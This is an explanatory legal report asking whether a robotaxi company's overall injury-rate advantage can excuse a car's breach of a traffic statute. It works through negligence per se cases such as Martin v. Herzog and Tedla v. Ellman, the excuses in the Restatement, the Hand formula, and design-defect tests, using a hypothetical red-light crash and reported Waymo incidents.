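# Can a strong overall safety record excuse an AI system's breach of a fixed safety rule?

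## The question and the legal terms it needs

An AI system may cause less harm overall than the people it replaces and still break a specific safety law. Whether the good record excuses the breach is a question for courts hearing damages suits, for regulators, and for the legislatures that write safety laws. Driverless taxis have made this question practical because traffic codes are full of fixed rules and operators can compare their cars' injuries per mile with those of human drivers. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo claims 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and that its cars have repeatedly driven past school buses whose stop lights were flashing.

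A system's aggregate safety record is the rate of harm it causes over all its use, usually compared with the rate for humans. A bright-line rule states exactly what one must or must not do and leaves no room for weighing costs and benefits at the moment of action. The duty to stop at a red light is the usual example. In this report, a breach is any single occasion when the system does what such a rule forbids, whether or not it hurts anyone.

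Suppose a company's robotaxis injure ten people over a distance in which human drivers on the same streets would injure fifty. One of the cars runs a red light, with no emergency forcing it to, and hits a pedestrian who is crossing with the signal, breaking her leg. She sues, and the company's lawyers respond that the fleet has injured forty fewer people than human drivers would have.

### Two readings of "careful"

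Whether the company was careful can be a question about its whole fleet or about one car at one junction. The fleet's safety rate is very good, but the car's conduct at the junction was plainly bad. Both can be true, so much depends on which question the court thinks it is deciding.

Human drivers raise the same ambiguity. In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, the law professors Cooter and Porat (2014) imagine a motorist driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles without cruise control. The limit is seventy miles an hour and he aims for sixty-five, but nobody can hold a speed exactly. Near the end of the trip, he is doing seventy-three when he has an accident he would have avoided at seventy. Cooter and Porat call his speed at that moment first-order precaution. Second-order precaution is whatever makes a lapse less likely or less serious, such as sleeping well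 the night before, checking the speedometer, or choosing a target below the limit. This driver took reasonable second-order precautions, but under the prevailing rule he is still liable, because courts in road cases are reluctant to hear the defence that a driver was careful in general and lapsed once.

A lapse does not always count as negligence. In *Plowman v. Digatono*, a Minnesota case that Cooter and Porat describe, a policeman looked away for a moment to hang up his radio microphone and ran into the car ahead. The jury found no negligence, and the appeal court upheld the finding. Courts also lower the standard of care for a driver caught in a sudden emergency that he did not cause. Cooter and Porat propose changing the law to allow a "lapse defense" in some circumstances, and so acknowledge that the law mostly does not excuse lapses.

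Fennell's *Accidents and Aggregates* treats the matter as one of framing, because a court has to decide how much of a person's conduct to consider before it can judge that conduct. For example, a driver's single moment of inattention may belong to a pattern of driving as careful as anyone could reasonably be expected to manage. The driver is careless if the court considers only that moment, but not if it considers the whole pattern.

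The robotaxi complicates this because it has no driver whose attention could wander. Whatever went wrong at the light came from software that engineers designed, tested and released earlier. In Cooter and Porat's terms, nearly everything the company itself did was second-order, which makes the fleet-wide reading more persuasive than it is for a human motorist. That doesn't settle the matter, because a company could build a fleet that is excellent on average and still have been careless about red lights.

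### What the pedestrian has to prove

Her most likely claim is negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the elements that a claimant, or plaintiff, must ordinarily establish: the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused her injury, and the injury is of a kind the law recognises. She must show that each element is more likely than not to be true.

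Duty and injury are straightforward here. Motorists owe pedestrians reasonable care, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants in most negligence cases do not even contest duty. A broken leg is a standard injury. But there must be an injury. Choi writes that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic citation, but no court will find that driver negligent. Something similar happened in Dallas in May 2026. *Waymo Robotaxi Blows Red Light on Irving Boulevard as Dallas Drivers Scramble* (Hoodline, 2026) describes a viewer's video of a Waymo car entering a junction against a solid red light while other drivers braked and swerved. The car broke the traffic rule, but no one was hurt, so a negligence suit would have had no injury to compensate.

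The two readings conflict over breach of duty, a legal term that doesn't simply mean breaking a rule. A company might break a traffic rule without a court finding a breach of duty, or the reverse. A jury usually decides what reasonable care required. Choi stresses that the measure is how people should behave, not how they usually do, and that following industry practice doesn't excuse a company if the whole industry takes too few precautions. The human rate behind the 80% figure reflects how people actually drive, including those who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Beating that rate shows that the fleet does better than ordinary driving, but it doesn't directly show that the company did what a reasonable company would have done about traffic signals. For some well-defined situations, including traffic safety, legislatures have also passed statutes whose violation can itself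 establish a lack of reasonable care, which is known as negligence per se.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach of duty, and that the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. If the breach was driving through the light, the link is obvious. If it was inadequate testing eight months earlier, the company can reply that better testing would not have caught this fault. So the wider view of the company's conduct, which allows its good record to be considered, also makes causation harder for the pedestrian to prove.

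When a taxi firm's employee negligently causes a collision while working, the firm may have to pay under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*. The firm's liability rests on that driver's carelessness, so its other drivers' clean records do not remove it. Some scholars want to treat an AI system's conduct like an employee's. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues against doing so for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Ramakrishnan thinks a court should examine whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might act dangerously, rather than whether the model itself "behaved reasonably".

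### Claims that do not depend on carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm they caused however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the textbook examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from blasting, where the victim is compensated even if the owner or blaster took reasonable precautions. Courts reserve strict liability for activities they class as abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon activities that carry large risks even when done carefully. If a court put robotaxis in that class, evidence of the company's care would not affect whether it owed an injured pedestrian compensation. A low injury rate might still matter earlier, when the court decides whether the activity is abnormally dangerous.

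Product liability falls somewhere between negligence and strict liability. The claimant generally has to show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the seller was negligent. The focus is on the product rather than the company's conduct. The defect may be in the design, in which case every unit shares it. The label "strict" can mislead. Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability law, so much of it resembles negligence.

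The pedestrian may not be able to bring all of these claims. Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to Ramakrishnan, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. A robotaxi is at least partly a car, which is certainly a product, but the company in the example runs the fleet itself and did not sell the pedestrian anything.

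### Regulators and criminal courts

A damages suit concerns one past injury, and a claimant who wins receives money. Compensatory damages are meant to put her in the position she would have been in without the injury. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish, and courts reserve them for particularly egregious conduct.

Regulators need no injured claimant and can act on a risk before it hurts anyone. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall of Waymo vehicles after several reports of the cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites. A recall is meant to correct the fault across the fleet and does not compensate anyone. Regulators may then check whether the correction worked. In November 2026, the US road safety agency was checking Waymo's software update concerning school buses. Hawkins reports that,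 in the agency's view, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had supposedly finished installing the update.

Criminal guilt requires more than civil liability does. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences usually require a worse state of mind than a lapse of attention. Cooter and Porat quote a judge in an Arkansas manslaughter case, *Porter v. State*, who suspected that most motorists had at some time run a stop sign through momentary inattention. The judge thought such a lapse was enough for a damages suit based on simple negligence but not for manslaughter. The same act can therefore lead to civil liability and a criminal acquittal without either court being wrong about what happened.

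### Weighing each case, or settling it in advance

The best-known attempt to say what reasonable care requires comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been away since the previous afternoon and nobody aboard knew that she was leaking. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving her unattended. The owner's duty, he wrote, depended on three things: the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the loss if it came (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A defendant who skipped a precaution is negligent if

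B < P × L

Suppose an extra software check that would stop the robotaxis from missing red lights costs $50,000 a year. Without it, there is a 2% chance each year of a red-light crash that would do $4 million of harm. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × $4,000,000 = $80,000, which is more than the check costs, so reasonable care requires the check. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be $40,000, and the company could reasonably go without the check.

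This calculation counts the harm that this one precaution would have prevented, not the 80% figure. A fleet far safer than human drivers may still have left out an easy check. The company's record can matter, since a fleet that hardly ever misses a signal has a small P, but the relevant record is the one at red lights. The overall injury rate is at best a rough substitute for it.

Hand said only that the algebra might make the idea clearer. He said there could be no general rule about when an attendant's absence makes a barge owner liable, and he held only that it was fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US tort law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists much the same considerations as the "primary factors" in judging reasonable care. Neither Hand's opinion nor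 the Restatement reduces the judgment to arithmetic, and courts seldom have numbers as tidy as the ones above.

Legislatures could instead have required barges to have an attendant aboard at all hours. That would have been a rule, whereas Hand was applying a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. Rules typically take more work to draw up, but standards take more work to use, both for people deciding what to do and for judges later. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

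Rules also fit some cases badly. Waiting for a green light at an empty junction with a clear view at three in the morning takes a minute and prevents almost no harm. Under the Hand formula, the driver might well be allowed to run the light. The traffic code still forbids it, because the legislature weighed the risk against the burden of waiting once, for all drivers at all hours, and did not leave that decision to the driver. When the robotaxi company cites its injury rate in response to the pedestrian, it is asking someone to redo the legislature's weighing.

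### Four uses of a good record

It matters who that somebody is and what the company wants from them. The company could use the same 80% figure for four purposes, and the answer may differ for each.

The company's most ambitious argument is that its safety record defeats liability outright. The company says that a fleet this safe is a careful fleet, so it breached no duty and the pedestrian's suit should fail even though the car ran the light. A court could accept this only if it read "careful" as describing the whole fleet and treated that reading as decisive.

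The company may instead offer the record as evidence for the jury to consider alongside the engineers' testimony and the test logs. Choi expects official AI safety standards, if they prove useful, to work roughly this way, so that compliance could be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof of it. The data behind the record may also count against the company, by showing that it knew its cars missed signals and released them anyway.

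A company found liable may still use its safety record to reduce a penalty. Punitive damages and regulatory fines depend partly on how badly the defendant behaved, and a long safe history seems relevant to that. Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, such as the pedestrian's hospital bill, which are the same no matter how many other people the fleet spared.

Finally, the company can take its figures to the legislature and ask for a different rule. Judges developed most of tort law, but state legislatures and Congress increasingly change it by statute. They can make suits easier or harder to bring, or replace them with a no-fault compensation scheme. They could also rewrite the traffic code for automated vehicles. A fleet-wide rate is natural evidence for lawmakers, because their rule would apply at every junction. A new rule would ordinarily apply only to later crashes, so the pedestrian's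 case would continue under the old one.

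## Court decisions on broken safety statutes

The pedestrian's lawyer would probably begin with the statute the car broke by running a red light, rather than with the Hand formula. In most US states, the unexcused breach of a safety statute is negligence per se, so the pedestrian does not have to prove what a reasonable robotaxi company would have done about traffic signals.

Under Section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the legislature designed the statute to protect against the type of accident that the conduct causes, and to protect people like the victim. The pedestrian's claim therefore requires an unexcused breach of a statute meant to prevent this type of accident and protect people like her, and the breach must have caused her broken leg.

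### A fixed standard

*Osborne v. McMasters*, decided in Minnesota in 1889, gave an early and clear account of the doctrine. A drugstore clerk sold a woman a deadly poison without the "Poison" label that a statute required. She did not know what it was, took some and died. The store's owner argued that he could not be sued because selling unlabelled poison had never been wrongful at common law, the law that judges develop by deciding cases. He also argued that if anyone was liable, it was the clerk. Justice Mitchell rejected both arguments. He wrote that negligence is the breach of a legal duty, whether the duty comes from the common law or from a statute. A court usually works out afterwards how much care the defendant owed. A statute replaces that inquiry with "a fixed standard", and breaking it is conclusive evidence of negligence. The owner was liable because the clerk had made the sale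 in the course of his job.

Mitchell did not mention in his opinion how many bottles the shop had labelled correctly, and on his reasoning the number could not have mattered because the duty applied to each sale. Proof that the shop had poisoned fewer customers than any other in the state would have shown that it was generally careful, which was no longer the issue once the statute applied.

The traffic code likewise requires a stop at each red signal, and the company cannot average what happened at one junction with all the stops its cars made properly. (Who counts as the violator when software drives depends on each state's statutes. The pedestrian's case assumes that the company answers for the car.)

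### The type of accident

A claimant cannot rely on just any broken statute. In *Gorris v Scott*, an English case of 1874, a shipowner had agreed to carry sheep to England from a foreign port, and the sea washed some of them overboard. He had ignored an order under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869 that required carriers to divide such sheep into pens of a set size with particular flooring, according to LawTeacher's *Gorris v Scott* (2019). The judges took the facts in the written claim as true, including the allegation that his neglect had caused the loss, so there was no jury trial.

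The owner of the sheep still lost. Chief Baron Kelly explained in his judgment, published by the law reporter ICLR, that Parliament had passed the Act only to keep infected animals from spreading disease, not to prevent drowning.

Legislatures make drivers stop at red lights so that they do not hit people who are crossing. The pedestrian was crossing when the robotaxi hit her, so she belongs to the protected class and suffered the type of accident the rule exists to prevent. If the car's only breach had been an expired registration, she would be in much the same position as the owner of the sheep, because the broken rule would not have been meant to prevent her injury.

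In *Gorris*, the court identified the specific danger behind one requirement, not the general good that the Act might do, in order to decide whether this claimant could rely on the breach. Nothing in that reasoning allows a defendant to pursue the same purpose by other means. It therefore does not support an argument by the company that its fleet already serves the purpose of traffic laws because it prevents more injuries than ordinary drivers do. Suppose a shipowner had skipped the pens and still landed healthier sheep, on average, than any of his rivals. If one animal had caught a disease because there was no pen around it, its owner would have had the kind of claim that *Gorris* leaves open.

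### The buggy without lights

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the New York Court of Appeals considered what the trial judge should have told the jury. On the night of August 21, 1915, William Martin was driving a buggy toward Tarrytown with his wife beside him, without the lights that the highway law required. Samuel Herzog's car, coming the other way, struck the buggy and threw both of them out, and Martin died. His widow sued, alleging that Herzog had crossed the centre of the road. Herzog replied that Martin had himself been negligent, which under the law of the time would defeat her claim completely. The victim had broken the statute, and the court applied to him the same doctrine it would have applied to a defendant.

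The trial judge told the jurors they could consider the missing lights, but that driving without them did not necessarily make Martin negligent. They found Herzog at fault and Martin blameless. An intermediate court ordered a new trial, and the Court of Appeals agreed that the instruction was wrong. Judge Cardozo wrote that the unexcused omission of the lights was "negligence in itself", not just some evidence of it, and that jurors have "no dispensing power" to relax a duty that one traveller owes another under a statute. He did not discuss how often Martin had driven with his lamps lit. If a driver's apparent good sense does not allow jurors to excuse a missing lamp, it is hard to see how a company's safe fleet could allow them to excuse a missed red light.

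Cardozo separated negligence from causation, so a traveller without lights loses only if the lack of lights contributed to the collision. He accepted that a road might be so well lit that lamps on a wagon would add nothing, but the offender would have to prove this, as "a kind of substituted performance". Mrs Martin said that the moon, an electric lamp and the car's headlights had lit the scene, and Judge Hogan, who dissented, thought the jury had believed her. An electric light was burning about 42 feet from the collision, and a witness sitting in her front room across the road had seen Martin driving along. The jury had also found that Herzog was on the wrong side of the road. On Hogan's view of the facts, lamps on the buggy would have made no difference.

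Substituted performance is the closest the opinion comes to a defence that something else provided the protection the statute required. The substitute must, however, work at the place and time of the accident. A street lamp beside the buggy might have let Herzog see it, but lamps on a thousand other buggies would not. Similarly, the robotaxi fleet spared forty people elsewhere, which did not protect the woman on the crossing. If the car had stopped at the light, it would not have hit her, and that is enough to show that the breach caused her injury.

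### The chiropractor without a licence

A clear breach of a safety statute can prove very little about negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (Lehman, 1926), a chiropractor had treated disease without the medical licence that New York required, which was a crime. One patient became paralysed after nine treatments and won $10,000. The trial judge had told the jury that the violation was "some evidence, more or less cogent, of negligence". Lehman held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial.

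He reasoned that the legislature required licences to protect the public from unskilled practitioners, so the patient had to show that the chiropractor lacked skill or care and that this caused her injury. A licence gives its holder no extra skill, and the same treatment would have injured her even if the chiropractor had been licensed. A breach of statute can be evidence of negligence only if it is logically connected to that negligence.

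As in the similar case of the chiropractor, a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi could not win just by showing that the company lacked a required permit. Running the red light is different because obeying that law would have prevented the collision.

Lehman's reasoning can also be used against the company. He wanted evidence about the treatment this patient received, and he thought the practitioner's legal status, a general fact, was too loosely connected with it. The fleet's overall injury rate is also a general fact. In *Brown* the general fact hurt the defendant, and nobody offered a good record as a defence, but it seems just as fair to demand a logical connection when the fact helps the defendant. The company would have to explain how injuring fewer people over millions of miles bears on what its car did at this light.

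### How much a breach proves

US courts disagree about the effect of breaching a safety statute, and they use three versions of the doctrine. New Mexico's is one of the stricter ones. Its standard jury instruction, set out in NMOneSource's *Violation of statute*, says that a party who violated the statute was negligent as a matter of law unless the jurors also find the violation excusable or justified. If a pedestrian shows that a company's self-driving car entered an intersection on red, the jury must find negligence unless the company proves an excuse. The company's safety record is relevant to negligence only if it helps prove that excuse.

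In other states, the breach raises a presumption that the violator can rebut. Michigan's leading case arose in March 1969, when a car driven by Karen Anderson hit Eleanor Zeni as she walked to work, causing a serious brain injury. Zeni was using a well-trodden path in the snow along the roadway, with her back to the traffic. A statute forbade pedestrians to walk on the main part of the road where there was a sidewalk. A security officer testified that the road was safer than the sidewalk in winter, and Zeni had fallen on the sidewalk several days earlier. The trial judge told the jurors that Zeni was negligent as a matter of law if she had violated the statute, but that she could still win if Anderson had a later chance to avoid hitting her. They awarded Zeni $30,000.

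In *Zeni v. Anderson*, Williams (1976) upheld the verdict but described the effect of a violation differently from the trial judge. He held that in Michigan, violating a safety statute creates only a prima facie case, which is enough to support a finding of negligence if the other side has no answer. The jury may consider whether the violation was adequately excused, and the list of recognised excuses is not exhaustive.

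*Lucas v. Carson*, one of the decisions that Williams approved, is the most favorable of these cases to a fleet operator. A driver's car had "inexplicably slid" into the back of another that was waiting at a traffic signal. She had no sudden emergency to point to, only evidence that she had been driving prudently throughout. The court thought this was enough for a jury to consider, but the evidence concerned how she was driving before that skid, not how many years she had gone without an accident.

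Under California's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes that a person failed to use due care if he violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was designed to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was in the class it was designed to protect. The violator can rebut the presumption by proving that he did what one might reasonably expect of an ordinarily prudent person "who desired to comply with the law". A robotaxi company whose car ran a red light would therefore need evidence that it wanted to comply with the law on red lights, not just that it wanted to hurt fewer people.

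In the weakest version of the rule, the breach is only evidence of negligence, to be weighed with the rest. Arkansas follows this version, as the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Is the Violation of a Statute Negligence Per Se* explains, quoting the state's supreme court. Cardozo noted in *Martin* that New York courts had similarly treated the breach of a local ordinance as only evidence of negligence, although critics found the distinction between ordinances and statutes illogical. A robotaxi's breach of a city ordinance might therefore have carried less weight there than its breach of a state traffic statute.

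An Arkansas jury could decide for itself how much weight to give the red-light violation, which Cardozo said a New York jury could not do. The company's good safety record could help it most here, if the judge admits it under the rules of evidence. The jurors would still have to decide whether the company took reasonable care to prevent this kind of collision, and a low injury rate might not persuade them if the company had a known fault in its signal detection.

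Judges have acknowledged drawbacks to each version. Williams thought the strict version could amount to liability without fault and impose ruinous damages for breaking a petty regulation. It also takes away the jury's usual job of setting the standard of care. In its favor, he quoted the argument that legislatures are better placed than judges and jurors to make informed value judgments, and that they announce them in advance. The Texas Supreme Court quoted a concern raised in a treatise that, if a breach is merely evidence, juries can set aside reasonable statutory requirements on the flimsiest excuse.

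Williams described another way a defendant could avoid being held to the statute. Traffic statutes are criminal laws, and a court may decline to use them as the standard of care in a damages suit unless the legislature has provided for civil liability. A judge could conceivably decide that a rule written for human drivers should not set the standard for a robotaxi. The pedestrian would then have to prove ordinary negligence, and the fleet's record could be evidence against her. That seems unlikely for a red light, since the danger to someone on the crossing is the same whether a person or a computer is driving.

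### Excuses and what a fleet's record could prove

Section 15 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists five excuses for violating a statute. None of them mentions the violator's past conduct, so a fleet's record can matter only if it helps to prove something else.

One excuse applies when a violation is reasonable in light of the person's childhood, physical disability or physical incapacitation. In *Impson v. Structural Metals, Inc.*, a Texas case, Greenhill (1972) gave examples for an earlier version of the list, including a blind man who unknowingly walks through a red light and a driver who has a heart attack at the wheel. The company might compare a sudden camera failure to the heart attack. A court probably would not extend an excuse about human bodies to equipment. If it did, the company would need the data from that camera, because a low injury rate does not show that this car's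 camera failed at this junction.

Another excuse protects someone who neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply. Greenhill's example is a driver at night who doesn't know his tail light has gone out. For the robotaxi, the equivalent might be a signal with a dead bulb or covered by snow.

Fleet data could be of some use here, but the injury rate would not. If the cars had correctly recognised millions of red lights, their failure to recognise this one would be a weak reason to suspect that something was wrong with the signal. A picture of the signal from the car's own cameras would be far better evidence. If it showed an ordinary red light in plain view, the company could hardly argue that it had no way of knowing the light was red.

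A violation is also excused when it results from the confusing way the authorities present the law's requirements to the public. Collective figures might be persuasive on this point if they were about the junction where the violation happened. If hundreds of human drivers had gone through the same light because its arrow seemed to belong to another lane, that would suggest the signal was confusing. A comparison of total injuries between robotaxis and human drivers would not show whether the signal was confusing.

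### When obeying is more dangerous

One excuse applies when obeying a statute would involve a greater risk of physical harm than breaking it. It has the best-known case of any of the excuses, *Tedla v. Ellman* (Lehman, 1939). Lehman had also written the chiropractor decision. Anna Tedla and her brother, John Bachek, were wheeling baby carriages full of junk eastward along Sunrise Highway in New York, after dark on a Sunday evening in December. The highway had two roadways with soft grass between them and no footpath. A 1933 statute required pedestrians to keep to the left of the centre line, where they would face oncoming traffic. Tedla and Bachek walked on the right instead, and a car hit them, injuring her and killing him.

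The defendants did not contest the driver's negligence on appeal. Relying on *Martin*, they argued that the walkers were also negligent as a matter of law because they had broken the statute. But a state policeman had testified that very few cars were going east at the time, while westbound Sunday night traffic was very heavy. To obey the statute, the pair would have had to walk beside the heavy traffic. Lehman thought it unreasonable to suppose that the legislature wanted pedestrians to follow a rule made for their safety when doing so would put them in greater danger. The court upheld the judgments for Tedla and her brother's estate, with two judges dissenting on the authority of *Martin*.

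Lehman did not overrule *Martin*. He distinguished statutes that prescribe a definite safeguard, such as lights on a buggy, from rules of the road. Once the legislature has required a safeguard, its necessity is no longer open to debate, and providing it cannot add to the danger. Rules of the road tell people how to proceed in usual conditions, and judges had long recognised exceptions to them. Someone who departs from such a rule without good reason is still at fault.

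The duty to stop at a red light looks more like a rule of the road than a safeguard such as the duty to carry a lamp on a buggy. A robotaxi that edged through a red light to escape a runaway lorry would therefore have a good excuse. The car in the pedestrian's case did not have that excuse, because no emergency forced it through the light and stopping would have endangered nobody.

The company could go further and argue that, because no software will obey every signal perfectly, it can guarantee compliance only by taking its cars off the road. On this argument, compliance carries the greater risk because human drivers would replace the cars and injure forty more people. This gives a legislature some reason to tolerate imperfect robotaxis, but as an excuse for this breach it depends on a strange reading of "compliance". Complying at a red light means stopping, and the car could have stopped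 without the company withdrawing its fleet. Tedla and her brother, by contrast, had to choose between two roadways, and the lawful one was more dangerous that evening.

Fleet data could support this excuse for a different sort of breach. Suppose the company programs its cars to cross a solid line when they pass a cyclist on a narrow road, and its data show fewer collisions when they cross than when they don't. The data would resemble the policeman's evidence in *Tedla*, which also described general traffic conditions rather than the one car that hit the pedestrians. They would compare the risk of breaking a rule with the risk of obeying it in the same situation. The company's 80% figure compares robotaxis with human drivers, so it would not show whether breaking the rule was safer.

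### Reasonable care in trying to comply

The remaining excuse in section 15 comes closest to helping a developer. A violation is not negligence if the person "exercises reasonable care in attempting to comply with the statute". A company that has spent years testing its software can document a great deal of care, but it must show care in complying with the particular statute it broke, and a low injury total is poor evidence of that.

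Suppose, for example, that human drivers would injure fifty people, five of them by running red lights, while the fleet injures ten, six of them by running red lights. The fleet has cut total injuries by 80% but raised injuries from running red lights by 20%. In this example, total injuries fall because the fleet's cars are never drunk and seldom speed, but the cars are slightly worse than people at noticing signals.

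A good driving record does little to help a driver who claims the excuse of having tried to comply. Suppose someone who has driven for thirty years without a ticket runs a red light because she is thinking about work. Her attempt to comply consists of what she did as she approached the light, such as watching it and braking in time. If she braked and her well-maintained brakes failed, she may have an excuse. If she never looked up, she did not attempt to comply, even though her record makes the lapse surprising.

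A developer makes most of its attempt to comply long before the car reaches the junction. Its engineers collect images of signals in low sun or partly hidden by lorries, train the system on them, run it through simulated junctions, and check that updates have not made it worse. In Cooter and Porat's terms this is second-order precaution, which usually does not excuse a human driver's lapse. But a company has few other ways of trying to stop at a red light. Its testing programme is itself an attempt to comply, whereas a motorist's history is only evidence that she usually made one. On the wording of section 15, a good enough programme for traffic signals could therefore excuse a breach, even though a good driving history would not.

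Courts may resist that reading. In *Impson*, a truck driver tried to overtake a car within 100 feet of an intersection, which Texas law prohibited. The car turned left, the truck struck it, and three people died. The trial court ruled for the victims' side. An intermediate court ordered a new trial because the defendants had introduced evidence of an excuse, but the Texas Supreme Court restored the original judgment because none of the excuses they offered was legally acceptable. Greenhill quoted the legal scholar Page Keeton's warning that ordinary care cannot automatically be an excuse. Otherwise, a violation would be negligence per se only when it was already a failure to take ordinary care, and the doctrine would add nothing to ordinary negligence law.

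The Texas court used the list in the second Restatement, from 1965, where the equivalent excuse covers someone who "is unable after reasonable diligence or care to comply". This is harder for the company to satisfy than the later wording. The robotaxi's brakes worked and the light was visible, so the car was able to stop in the ordinary sense. The company would have to argue that, despite every reasonable effort, its software was unable to recognise this particular signal. Under the newer text, it can try to show that it took reasonable care in attempting to comply, without proving that compliance was impossible. The same testing programme might therefore be enough to excuse the breach in one state but not in another.

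Much may also depend on whether a court likens the software to a car part or to a driver. Greenhill's examples include brakes that fail unexpectedly and a tyre that bursts although the driver reasonably thought it sound. A driver relies on such parts to obey the law, and they can fail even when she is careful. The company will argue that its signal-detection software is also a component that passed inspection and then failed. The pedestrian will answer that the software was the driver, that noticing red lights is the driver's job, and that a driver who fails to notice one has no excuse. None of these older cases settles the point, because a person was in control in all of them.

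Even if the company won the argument about components, it might still be unable to blame its suppliers. In a brake-failure case that reached the Supreme Court of California, the trial judge's instruction covered negligence by any employee or contractor the defendant had hired to inspect or repair the brakes. If a court took the same view of a robotaxi company, the company would be responsible for an outside firm's carelessness in testing its signal detection.

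Unlike motorists, developers also know roughly how often they will break the rule. Suppose tests show that the software misses one red light in a million. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each meeting 100 red lights a day, meets 200,000 a day, so the company should expect a missed light about every five days. The pedestrian can argue that the company released the cars knowing this would happen. The company can argue that one in a million is an extraordinarily low rate and that reasonable care has never meant perfection. Section 15 supports the company to that extent, because an excuse for attempting to comply is needed only when the attempt fails.

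The Hand formula, applied only to red lights, is probably the better test. If the $50,000 software check from the earlier example would have found this fault and was worth its cost, the company did not take reasonable care in attempting to comply, however many other tests it ran.

Earlier breaches make the excuse harder to prove. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so if one misses a light, the others may too. From then on, reasonable care includes finding out what happened and fixing it. Hawkins reports that Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses even after a software update. Such an update is evidence that the company tried to comply, but if breaches continue, an opponent can argue that it did not try hard enough or did not check whether the repair had worked.

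A company relying on this excuse would need to show how often its cars missed red signals, how it tested the cars at junctions like this one, which failures it already knew about, and what it did about them. Gaps in those records would count against the company in places like New Mexico, where the violator bears the burden of proof.

### Why obeying the law is not proof of care

Compliance with a safety statute does not settle whether a defendant was negligent, the way a breach can. If a robotaxi hits a child while driving at the speed limit past a school gate as children come out, a jury may still decide that a reasonable driver would have slowed down. Section 16 of the same Restatement treats compliance with a statute as evidence of care but allows the jury to find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. New Mexico's jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*,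 likewise treats compliance with government rules as evidence of ordinary care, but not as conclusive evidence.

The usual explanation is that safety statutes set a minimum. Anyone who falls below it has taken too little care, but meeting it may not be enough. According to Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se*, the common law typically sets its own minimum standard for acceptable behaviour, whatever the statute requires. Lehman observed in *Tedla* that legislatures write rules of the road for usual conditions and cannot list everything that prudence might require in a particular situation.

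There may also be a historical reason. Geistfeld (2023) describes how American courts began regulating safety in the nineteenth century, when there were few other regulators. Administrative agencies later emerged to do that work, but courts seemed unwilling to give up their role and kept holding defendants to the judges' own standard of reasonable care.

Arkansas treats breach and compliance more alike. Breaching a safety statute there is only evidence of negligence, and Mitchell Williams notes that compliance does not settle the issue in the defendant's favour.

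This makes it harder for the company to argue that its safety record should defeat the claim outright. Even proof that its cars had obeyed every traffic statute on every trip would only be good evidence of care in an ordinary negligence suit, and a jury could still find against the company. An injury rate below that of human drivers does not show compliance with any traffic statute, so it would be odd to give it more weight than perfect compliance. The company cannot claim perfect compliance in the pedestrian's case, because its car went through the red light.

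## Safety records in product liability cases

The pedestrian can also argue that the robotaxi was defective, if the court accepts that the car and its software are a product. Her lawyer would most likely allege a design defect. The company's 80% figure looks more relevant to this claim than to the traffic code, because the claim concerns the whole design and the figure measures how that design performs. But courts usually consider whether the design could have been safer, which a comparison with human drivers doesn't show.

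### Two tests for a defective design

Under the older test, called consumer expectations, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people expect a driverless taxi to stop at a red light in plain view. The company might reply that nobody expects a machine to be perfect, and a jury could accept that one missed light in a million is within what people expect. Some courts limit the test. The Supreme Court of California held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that it applies only when jurors can judge the product's safety from everyday experience. Jurors know what a car should do at a red light, but the company would argue that they need experts to judge the software that failed to detect the light.

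Consumers' expectations come partly from advertising, which can hurt a manufacturer in court. *Benavides v. Tesla* was a Florida case about a crash in a car using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. She allowed the jury to consider public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and the company's promotional videos. Both could help jurors decide what an ordinary consumer would have expected Autopilot to do. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company that advertises its cars as five times safer than human drivers may lead people to expect more of those cars at red lights.

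The other test, risk-utility, weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The best-known version is Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant must normally identify the alternative and show that it was feasible.

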